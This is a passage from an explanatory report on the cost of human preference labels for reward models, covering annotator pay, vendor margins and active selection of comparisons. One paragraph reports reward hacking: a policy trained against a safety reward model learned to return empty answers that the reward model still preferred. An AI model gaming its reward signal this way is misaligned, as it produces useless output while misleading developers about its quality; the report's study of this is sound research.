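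A reward model may need far fewer extra labels than these figures suggest, because groups share most of their preferences. In the linear model that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of features. Suppose preferences depend on 100 features, and groups differ in how they weigh only five of them. Ten separate reward models would have to learn 1,000 weights in total. One model with 100 shared weights and five adjustments per group would have to learn 150, so it would need about one and a half times as many labels as a model of one group, rather than ten times as many. The developer would get this saving only by recording which group each label came from, and only if the answers being compared differ on those five features. Nobody has measured how many features real groups weigh differently.

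## What a label costs and where the money goes

Pay for the annotator's time is the easiest part of a label's price to estimate, but reported times and hourly rates both vary about a hundredfold. Times range from a few seconds to seven minutes per comparison, and rates range from about €3 to $375 an hour.

### Minutes and hourly pay

The table combines times for several kinds of label with two hourly rates, $31 for an average annotator and $111 for a professional such as a doctor or lawyer. The first four times come from the experiments described earlier. The ten minutes in the last row is an assumption for comparisons that require the annotator to check facts, run code or follow a long calculation.

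| Task | Time per label | Pay at $31 an hour | Pay at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two short video clips | 3.6 seconds | $0.03 | $0.11 |
| Compare two short summaries | 61.5 seconds | $0.53 | $1.90 |
| Write a short summary | 195.5 seconds | $1.68 | $6.03 |
| Compare two long answers | 419 seconds | $3.61 | $12.92 |
| Compare two specialist answers (assumed) | 10 minutes | $5.17 | $18.50 |

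At ten minutes each, 20,000 comparisons take 3,333 hours and cost about $103,000 at the lower pay rate or $370,000 at the higher. If the task were as quick as comparing short summaries, they would cost less than $11,000 at the lower rate, so it is worth timing a trial batch before setting a budget.

The $31 is a US average for early 2026 from *AI Trainer Salary* by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to label data for AI developers. Mercor compiled the figure from job sites. ZipRecruiter's *Professional Ai Trainer* gives a slightly lower average of $27.04 for June 2026.

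The $111 is less certain. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article in Dagens PS, took it from Mercor's page for experts. Other averages for the company in 2026 range from $86, which Fortune (2026) found on Mercor's website in January, to around $125, which chief executive Brendan Foody gave Fast Company. By the autumn, Mercor's homepage showed an average contracted rate of $91, which would bring the $370,000 down to $303,000. Rates also vary widely between professions. According to Dagens PS, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Bethan Staton of the Financial Times reports rates of up to $375 for radiologists.

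### Checks, discarded labels and recruitment

For a developer who buys from a vendor, a simple formula covers the main parts of the overhead:

price per usable label = pay per label / [(1 − c)(1 − d) s]

Here c is the share of judgements used only to check annotators, d is the share of the remaining labels that the developer discards, and s is the share of the vendor's price that reaches annotators. The value used for c is 15%, the middle of the range that Stiennon and colleagues used. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says that Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70% of its gross revenue, so s is about two-thirds. Nobody has published a typical value for d, so the 20% used here is an assumption.

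With these values, each usable label costs 2.2 times the annotator's pay. A usable ten-minute comparison costs $11.40 at the lower rate and $40.80 at the higher one, so 20,000 of them cost $228,000 or $816,000. Of each dollar the developer spends, the vendor keeps about 33 cents, 10 cents pay for checks, 11 for discarded labels and 45 for labels that train the model.

Recruitment adds a cost for each person, regardless of how many labels they produce. Mercor tells applicants that onboarding and initial tests can take two to three hours. If 100 people share the 3,333 hours of comparisons, each works about 33 hours, and two and a half hours of onboarding adds 7.5% to the time. If 1,000 people share the work, onboarding adds 75%. Recruiting a wider range of annotators makes each label more expensive even if the hourly rate stays the same.

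Many annotators work short hours. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) report in *When you go from $2 million a month* that Mercor pays over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors who are active each week. That is roughly $470 a week each, or five hours' work at the average of $95 an hour that Staton reports. For someone working those hours, onboarding takes as long as half a week's work. The developer may not pay for that time, since some companies don't pay applicants to take the tests.

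The buyer's staff also spend time that doesn't appear on the vendor's invoice. Before work begins, they have to agree on written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents covering priorities and corner cases. If the instructions are ambiguous, the buyer may find out only after paying for a batch of inconsistent labels.

### A contract for half a million dollars

Lambert describes a typical small purchase of preference data as a contract worth about $500,000, with deliveries every week for six weeks.

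Finding a vendor can be hard because vendors have a limited supply of annotators and tend to favour customers with large budgets or famous names. A new company may have to wait, though vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers. Customers have to book work in high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

The first deliveries are small and serve partly as a test. The developer reads the labels, discards many of them, and revises the instructions with the vendor to clear up misunderstandings. Later batches are bigger, and the developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but this doesn't always happen. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, his team at Hugging Face bought preference data on a six-week schedule and got no meaningful improvement on its tests, because the team wasn't yet ready to use the data.

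Under the assumptions above, $500,000 buys about 44,000 usable comparisons at the lower rate and 12,000 at the higher one. The larger number is about two-thirds of what Stiennon and colleagues used for short summaries. At $11.40 each, the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2 would have cost $16 million. Meta hasn't published what it paid, but Interconnects describes data budgets of more than $10 million for fine-tuning.

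Late labels add to the expense because the training team has to wait and the comparisons go out of date. Lambert says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. A vendor can also become unavailable. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by Wired and The Information.

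A contract may also limit what the buyer can do with the labels. Standard terms often forbid publishing anything made with the data, which matters to university groups and developers of open models.

### How vendors earn their share

Financial documents seen by The Information show that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors.

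According to 茄子's account of the documents, Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The 27% figure is consistent with the payouts of $2 million a day that Brazeal and Shimozawa report. Those payouts come to $730 million a year, or 73% of the $1 billion in annualised revenue that Mercor had passed earlier in the year.

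The same documents forecast a margin of 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay were still the only direct cost, contractors would receive 44% of revenue. A comparison that earns an expert $18.50 would then cost the buyer $42, not counting checks or discarded work, compared with about $28 at the contractors' present share of two-thirds.

The vendor pays for recruiters, software and quality checks out of its share, and AI now does some of that work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

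Some vendors have stopped charging for labour by the hour. Snorkel AI, for example, sells finished datasets and simulated workplaces in which AI systems practise tasks. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, says in Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* that this lets the company pay experts more and still protect its margins. Experts design the tasks and the rules for grading them, while AI does much of the checking. Snorkel's annualised revenue passed $350 million in September 2026, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier.

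Vendors can also sell the same dataset to several developers, as a Mercor vice-president explains in 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about data companies in China and the United States. If three developers share a task that cost $900 to produce, each has to cover only $300, but none gains an advantage over the other two. Preference labels are harder to share because each developer wants comparisons of its own model's outputs.

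A single item can be expensive. According to 硅星人Pro's article, sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440, at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar) for a record of how someone used a product, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work.

Vendors base their quotes partly on how long the experts will take and what they normally earn. Some tasks have 40 or 50 grading criteria, and a few have more than 100. If an expert earning $111 an hour spends ten minutes writing each of 45 criteria, the criteria cost $833, not including the cost of building the software the task needs.

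### Why better models need scarcer experts

As models improve, annotators need more knowledge to tell which of two answers is better. Suppose a chatbot writes two fluent answers to a medical question, and one recommends the wrong dose. A doctor picks the better answer on 84% of such pairs, and an annotator without medical training on 60%. If mistakes are independent, it would take 25 such annotators to match the doctor's accuracy by majority vote. At the rates in the table, they would cost $129, compared with $18.50 for the doctor.

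On an easy pair, an expert and an untrained annotator would both be right 84% of the time, but the untrained annotator does the job for $5.17. Experts are therefore worth their higher pay only on questions that others can't judge, and such questions make up a larger share as models improve.

Experts also write problems to expose a model's weaknesses, and then correct the model's answers. A problem that the model solves easily is of little use for this, so

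cost per useful problem = cost of writing a problem / share of problems the model gets wrong

A problem that takes two hours to write at $111 an hour costs $222. If a problem is useful only when the model fails on it, each useful one costs $444 while the model fails on half of them, and $4,440 once it fails on only one in twenty. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, another data vendor. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them within half an hour.

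The average human label can become more expensive even if no profession's pay rises, because developers increasingly give easy comparisons to much cheaper AI judges and the labels they still buy from people are the harder ones.

Most claims of a shortage come from people who sell expert labour. Foody told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, and he argued in a 2026 article that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. The reported averages for hourly pay at Mercor don't show a clear rise during 2026, although a change in the mix of professions could hide one.

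Buyers are becoming more selective too. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers now calculate what they gain from a purchase, retrain models without particular datasets to see whether the data helped, and blacklist suppliers who send messy data. They also expand the data they buy, for example by rewording 100,000 items to make 300,000.

### Pay and conditions at the low end

Many annotators earn far less than these experts. Mercor puts pay for basic work, which includes rating chatbot answers as a generalist, at $12 to $25 an hour, but Fortune found it offering bilingual experts $10 an hour. According to Dagens PS, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported in April 2026 that one company was recruiting Swedish-speaking data labellers by promising at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

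Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. Someone who spends two and a half hours on unpaid tests and then gets ten hours of work at $31 earns $24.80 an hour overall. Dagens PS describes repeated complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work. It also cites a worker who denied accusations of cheating but had their account closed over them, with $3,000 of work unpaid. These are individual reports on public websites, so they don't show how common such treatment is.

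Business Insider interviewed more than 60 data labellers around the world. According to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's report, the work can pay thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes draining. Projects come and go, so Mercor advises people to sign up with two or three platforms.

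Low pay may also harm the developer, because an annotator who earns €3 an hour has good reason to hurry or to paste in a chatbot's answer. Interconnects notes that buyers find it increasingly hard to verify that none of a vendor's "human" data came from a language model. A developer who pays for human judgement but receives chatbot answers has overpaid, and may not find out until after the model has been trained.

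### Labelling compared with computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that developers spent 3.1 times as much on data labelling in 2024 as on computing for their final training runs. They divided the estimated total revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the estimated computing cost of training six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

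The two sides of this ratio cover different things. Vendors' revenue comes from demonstrations, evaluations and other work as well as preference labels, and some of it comes from developers whose models aren't on the list. Surge, for example, supplies Google, but none of the six models is Google's.

The computing side is much narrower because it leaves out experiments, failed runs and models that developers never released, while vendors' revenue includes labels that developers tried and threw away. A fairer comparison would count unsuccessful work on both sides.

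In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development computing that went to the final runs of released models.

| Company | R&D computing in the period studied | Share spent on final runs | Labelling cost as a share of R&D computing, if Zhu and Kang's 3.1 applied |
|---|---|---|---|
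| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 30% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 38% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 70% |

The last column multiplies 3.1 by each company's share. It is only a rough guide, because Zhu and Kang's ratio is for the whole industry and the three companies are very different. Denain and Wu's estimates are also uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% if its video models are left out of the final runs. But in all three cases, a labelling bill three times the cost of the final runs would still be smaller than the bill for research computing.

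Actual spending in 2024 supports the same conclusion. Scale AI earned about $870 million that year, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote, and 硅星人Pro puts Surge's revenue at about $1.2 billion. Together the two companies took in about $2.1 billion from all their customers, less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing. That total is about four times the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on its final training runs, so Zhu and Kang may well be right about that narrower comparison.

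Zhu and Kang's estimate that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024 is much less believable. If the total had grown that much, $2.1 billion in 2024 would imply only about $24 million in 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, which was trained using 1.4 million comparisons. Zhu and Kang say the figure is largely due to Mercor, whose annual revenue had grown very quickly from about $1 million, so they may have averaged the companies' growth rates.

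Spending on computing has since risen sharply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. This includes the computing used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. If the split stayed the same, research and training would now take about $24 billion a year.

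Labelling companies have also grown quickly, but from a smaller base. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports nearly $1 billion for Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates. Together with Snorkel, at $350 million, they take in about $3.4 billion a year from all their customers, roughly a seventh of the estimate for Anthropic's research and training alone. No comparable 2026 figures are available for Surge or Scale, and including those companies would narrow the gap.

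For a small team that adapts an existing model, labels can easily cost more than computing. Zhu and Kang calculated what labels would cost for two models if people charged $100 per example. Training MiniMax-M1 with reinforcement learning took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples, which would cost $14 million to label. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 to label. Neither team is known to have paid anything like these amounts for labels.

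The $100 is a guess, but human labels would have cost more than computing at any price above $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. At $31 an hour, before any overhead, that pays for about seven minutes of an annotator's time per example for MiniMax-M1 and 70 seconds for SkyRL-SQL.

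## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

When a usable comparison costs $11, using some computing to choose what to compare can be worthwhile. If the policy writes 16 summaries of the bridge article, there are 120 possible pairs, and the developer may want to pay for a judgement on only one. A vote between two summaries that differ by a comma would teach the reward model almost nothing, while a vote between two that differ in whether they mention the ferry would affect the scores of many other summaries.

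In active selection, the developer picks pairs by how much their labels are likely to teach. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used a loop that is typical of these methods:

1. Draw a large random batch of prompts.
2. Have the current policy write a pair of answers to each prompt.
3. Score every pair with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful its label would be.
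4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to annotators.
5. Fine-tune the policy on their choices, then return to step 1 until the labelling budget runs out.

Other methods update a reward model in step 5 as well, or choose among many answers to the same prompt. The usual baseline picks pairs at random, which takes almost no computation.

### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

A reward model may give summary A a 50% chance of beating summary B because hundreds of similar comparisons have shown that people are evenly split, or because its training data contains nothing like these summaries. One more vote adds little information in the first case but could add a lot in the second.

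Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in people's choices, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Only the epistemic part shrinks as labels come in. To estimate it, researchers often train an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights, and measure how far their predictions differ. If P is the predicted chance that an annotator picks A, the variance of a single choice splits into two parts:

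total variance = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P

Across the ensemble, the average of P(1 − P) estimates the noise in human choices, and the variance of P estimates the uncertainty that labels can reduce. The table shows an ensemble of four.

| Pair of summaries | Four predictions of P | Noise | Reducible uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain against lively | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
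| Plain against verse | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%, so it can't distinguish between these two pairs. A rule that picks the pair with the largest variance of P selects the one with the verse summary for the annotator.

### A tenfold saving in simulation

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest gain so far from a method of this kind. The Google DeepMind team started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one comparison per prompt in batches of 64. Instead of human annotators, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

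For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicted which response a simulated annotator would choose in each of the 120 possible pairs, and the annotator then labelled the pair whose predictions had the greatest variance. Each head is a small network that turns a large network's internal description of a response into a reward. All the heads share the same large network, so together they add less than 5% to its parameters.

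Each head is the sum of two small networks, one that training adjusts and one that keeps its random starting weights. Training brings the heads' predictions together on responses like those already labelled, while the fixed random networks help keep them apart elsewhere. Even before any training on labels, the ensemble picked out sensible pairs. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a remark about the water in vegetables, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

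After each batch of 64 choices, the team updated the reward model and then the policy, instead of waiting for the full set of labels. Earlier methods that updated continuously tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, the team added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy:

signal for response Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

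If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of beating Y′, the signals without ε are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. An ε of 0.05 changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. Asghari and colleagues show that adding ε prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One possibility is that making a response less likely frees up probability for any other text, including text that no label covers, so it is safer for the positive signals to be larger than the negative ones.

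The resulting policy was trained on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched one trained offline on 200,000. If each label took 61.5 seconds, the time Scheurer and colleagues measured for short summaries, the 180,000 labels saved would have taken about 3,100 hours.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

Selection accounts for only part of the reduction in labels, because the offline baseline lacked several other features of the new method. All its comparisons were between responses from the starting policy, and labels on a policy's current outputs are usually more useful. It had no affirmative nudge. It also trained the policy on random pairs of responses, whereas the new method mostly used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16. That last change needs no extra labels, so a developer could try it with offline data too.

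Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that had all these features but sent the annotator a random pair from the 16. Comparing this version with the full method gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of selection. The full method also used a more elaborate reward head, but they found that this didn't help the other methods. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring very large gains. They plot all the win rates, but the only multiple they state is for the two combined, compared with offline training.

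Most developers who can afford 200,000 labels wouldn't collect them all on outputs from the starting policy. Anthropic and Meta were already collecting labels in weekly rounds by 2022 and 2023, and a developer who does the same should expect to reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted this curve to the win rates of each method:

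w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting policy after n labels, and a and b are constants for each method. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n selected ones is proportional to n raised to the power b(selected)/b(offline). For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, that ratio has to be about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at 1 million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500. A modest error in either fitted exponent can therefore change the estimated gain at 1 million labels by a factor of several.

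The fit also has to hold far outside the data. The experiment used one label for each of 200,000 prompts, so 1 million labels is 5 times its size and 1 billion is 5,000 times. The experiment doesn't rule out a different curve at those sizes. The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, but offline training could level off well before that. Aouad and colleagues' result that gains from offline data grow roughly as √(log M) also suggests very slow progress at these sizes.

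When the offline curve is this flat, many times more labels can correspond to only a moderate difference in quality. If the offline exponent b were 0.05, going from 200,000 labels to 1 billion would cut the share of comparisons the policy loses to the starting model by about a third, for example from 30% to 20%. That ten-point improvement is worthwhile, but it sounds much smaller than a factor of 1,000.

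Even the tenfold result depends on a simulated annotator, which both supplied the training labels and scored the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator would have a higher win rate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from its own experiments with automated judges. By step 500, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained against a safety reward model returned an empty answer to all 16 prompts examined, but the reward model still preferred it to the starting policy more than 70% of the time.

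There is no sign that anything like this happened to Asghari's policies, and the sample answers in the paper look sensible. The simulator is also much larger than the policy, and the team hoped this would make its choices as hard to learn as people's. But the simulator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, unlike people's. An outside group can't easily check the result with human annotators, because the prompts come from an internal collection and the team chose not to publish enough detail to reproduce the work. The tenfold gain is good evidence about one simulated annotator, and nobody has tested the projected thousandfold gain.

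### Informative labels and better answers

Asghari and colleagues say earlier work achieved two- to fivefold gains on a much narrower range of prompts. But some of the same researchers had already reported a tenfold gain in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, the language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed while the reward model learned and picked the best of 100 responses to each prompt. The gain therefore came from the choice of comparisons, not from improvements to the language model.

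The team compared four ways of choosing two of the 100 responses:

| Method | How it chooses the pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | At random | Slowest to learn |
| Boltzmann | Favours responses that a single reward model scores highly | Best of the methods without an uncertainty estimate |
| Infomax | Picks the pair with the greatest variance in predicted choice | Very good early, then far behind the best |
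| Double Thompson sampling | Picks the favourite responses of two randomly drawn reward heads | Best overall |

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that passive selection used to reach the same level. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax did worse because it gathers information whether or not the information helps to find good responses. Suppose every reward head gives two inaccurate summaries of the bridge article lower scores than the accurate ones, but the heads disagree about which of the two is worse. Infomax may select that pair for labelling. Double Thompson sampling normally won't, because no head scores either summary highest.

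The tenfold figure may overstate the benefit of active selection. At each update, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 labels, so the passive version could not keep training on most of its 30,000. The annotator was again a simulator, though a noisy one that gave the same answer twice to the same question only 62% of the time on average.

Asghari's method chooses the comparisons with the greatest variance, as infomax does, even though infomax did worse in a 2024 comparison of methods. Infomax's weakness may matter less when the policy improves during training, because fewer of the policy's responses are plainly bad. Asghari and colleagues list better exploration as future work.

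Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, started from a different goal, which was to get the winner of every pair right. A winner is clear once the plausible values of the reward gap all lie on one side of zero, so their rule picks the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
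|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.05 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would choose pair A, and a rule based only on the smallest gap would choose pair C. The winner in each of those pairs is already known, so Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair B.

They proved that this can save many labels. In their example, d pairs have nothing in common, so a vote on one gives no information about the others. One pair has a small gap g, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that always reduces the largest margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/g² of them. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/g². With 100 pairs and g = 0.1, those expressions come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

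The near-tie rule can use most of a labelling budget on close pairs, where mistakes matter least. Zhao and Jun do not settle how reward model accuracy affects the trained policy, but they did check whether their reward models chose better responses. They trained reward heads on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, and had each head pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks. On average, the near-tie rule did better than all five alternatives, including random selection, at each of three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

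In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) borrowed the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar scores. They simulated both the comparisons and the 100 items being compared, each of which had a hidden value. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs the items whose chances of winning are closest to equal. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

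This sevenfold gain probably won't carry over to language models. The 100 items have no features in common, so each needs its own comparisons, whereas a reward model generalises between responses. With 2,500 comparisons, each item appears in about 50. There are only 4,950 possible pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair about three and a half times. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to collect better data for a reward model, but they didn't train one.

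### When random selection does as well

Experiments with real human labels have found smaller gains, or none. Gleave and Irving trained a 417-million-parameter reward model on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They revealed up to 4,096 labels to the model, choosing each from 16 random comparisons. They tried choosing by uncertainty sampling, by greatest variance across an ensemble, and by a form of Thompson sampling. None of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

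To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the labels, treated its predictions as the truth and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Every member had started from the same pretrained language model, and Gleave and Irving suspect that this left the members too similar. Uncertainty sampling had a further problem, because human choices on many of these pairs are close to random and it favours those pairs.

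Selection had worked better on control tasks, where Christiano and colleagues also used an ensemble to choose which video clips people compared. Gleave and Irving report that this improved label efficiency on about three-quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks, though results varied a lot between tasks. They also note that most earlier work on uncertainty trained models from scratch, which avoids the problem of near-identical ensemble members.

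Later work supports their diagnosis. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes BAL-PM, a method that needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit comparisons (a 1.5-fold gain) and 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries (a 3.1-fold gain). The BAL-PM researchers attribute an earlier failure of active selection to poor estimates of uncertainty. Asghari and Dwaracherla also took steps to keep their reward heads different from one another.

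A rough calculation shows how much depends on these estimates. Suppose the information in a label varies between candidate pairs with a standard deviation of c times the average, and the acquisition function's estimates have a correlation ρ with the true values. If both are normally distributed, choosing the best-looking of N pairs gives

information per label, relative to random = 1 + ρ × c × e(N)

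where e(N) is the same quantity as in best-of-N sampling, about 1.77 for N = 16.

| Quality of the estimates | Candidates differ a lot (c = 0.5) | Candidates are similar (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (ρ = 1) | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| Weak (ρ = 0.36) | 1.32 | 1.06 |

Random selection therefore does almost as well when the estimates are poor or the candidates are equally informative. A modest gain is also easy to miss. Getting 1.32 times as much from each label is like having 32% more labels, which adds less than half a point of accuracy on Stiennon's trend of 1.1 points per doubling. Gleave and Irving's result rules out a large gain in their set-up, but perhaps not the 33% saving BAL-PM achieved on the same kind of data.

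Oh and colleagues tested ways of choosing comparisons during online DPO, using automated judges and four policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the trained policy beat its starting point in some of the harmlessness tests, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
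| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% |

They conclude that selection brings almost no benefit, and suggest that a policy's own fresh outputs are already good training material and that well-pretrained models need little steering. Gemma is the main exception. Its average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 points with random pairs, with very large differences between runs, but hardly changed with selected pairs. Selection may make a fragile model less likely to collapse, but three runs are too few to establish that.

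This study's selection rule was quite different from ensemble disagreement. It kept the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Unpredictable wording isn't the same as uncertainty about what people prefer, and a large implied gap may mean that the model already separates the two answers clearly. The results are good evidence against this rule, but they don't show whether selecting by ensemble disagreement would also have failed.

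### Extra computing and extra waiting

Oh and colleagues also found that one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds when pairs were chosen at random. They regard this twentyfold increase as hard to justify, which is true when a program supplies the labels almost for free.

When people do the labelling, selecting comparisons would save money if it cut the number of labels by even 1%. The extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents on a processor that rents for $4 an hour. The training batches contained 64 pairs, and 64 comparisons of short summaries cost about $34 in annotators' pay at $31 an hour. Generating more responses per label needn't mean generating more in total, either. Asghari's method generates about 32 responses per label, counting those used only to train the policy, while the offline baseline generates about four.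 But Asghari's method uses a tenth as many labels, so it generates 640,000 responses in total, compared with 800,000 for the baseline.

Waiting for annotators is the more serious drawback. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the choice of pairs in each round depends on the answers from the one before. If 64 annotators were always ready and took 61.5 seconds per label, the labelling would take a little over five hours. If each batch came back the next day, the rounds would take ten months, and with weekly deliveries they would take six years. Random pairs from a fixed policy avoid this delay because a developer can prepare all of them in advance.

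Larger batches would shorten the wait, but the model would choose more of the pairs before learning from recent answers. Asghari and colleagues did not test how quickly the gain shrinks as batches grow. The only other schedule they tried updated the policy every 25,600 labels, and by then their main method had matched the offline result. A developer could also select the next batch while annotators are still labelling the current one. Tang and colleagues found that slightly out-of-date pairs did not harm online training, so a delay of a batch or two may not matter much.

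## Getting more information from each human judgement

An annotator who picks the better of two summaries of the bridge article has usually noticed more than the choice records. They may know that summary B has the date wrong and that it would be fine if someone corrected one phrase. A developer can ask for this detail too, but it takes time to give, so the useful measure is

gain per hour = comparisons that one richer label replaces × (time per comparison / time per richer label)

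A label that replaces five comparisons but takes ten times as long scores 0.5, and the developer would do better to buy comparisons.

### Ranking several outputs

Instead of choosing between two outputs, the annotator can put K of them in order, which gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The developer can train the reward model on these pairs with the usual loss, or use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the outputs, then the best of those left, and so on:

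P(ranking) = product over positions of [exp r(output placed there) / sum of exp r over outputs not yet placed]

The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. An annotator who misreads the best of nine summaries and puts it last gets eight pairs wrong at once. Under the Plackett-Luce model, when the outputs are about equally good, a ranking has the same Fisher information about the reward gaps as

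2 × [K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs.

| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Equivalent independent comparisons | Bits, if annotators make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 18.5 |

When a person ranks K responses, the number of pairs grows with the square of K, but the information grows only in proportion to K. A developer who counts each ranking of nine responses as 36 labels therefore overstates the amount of data about threefold.

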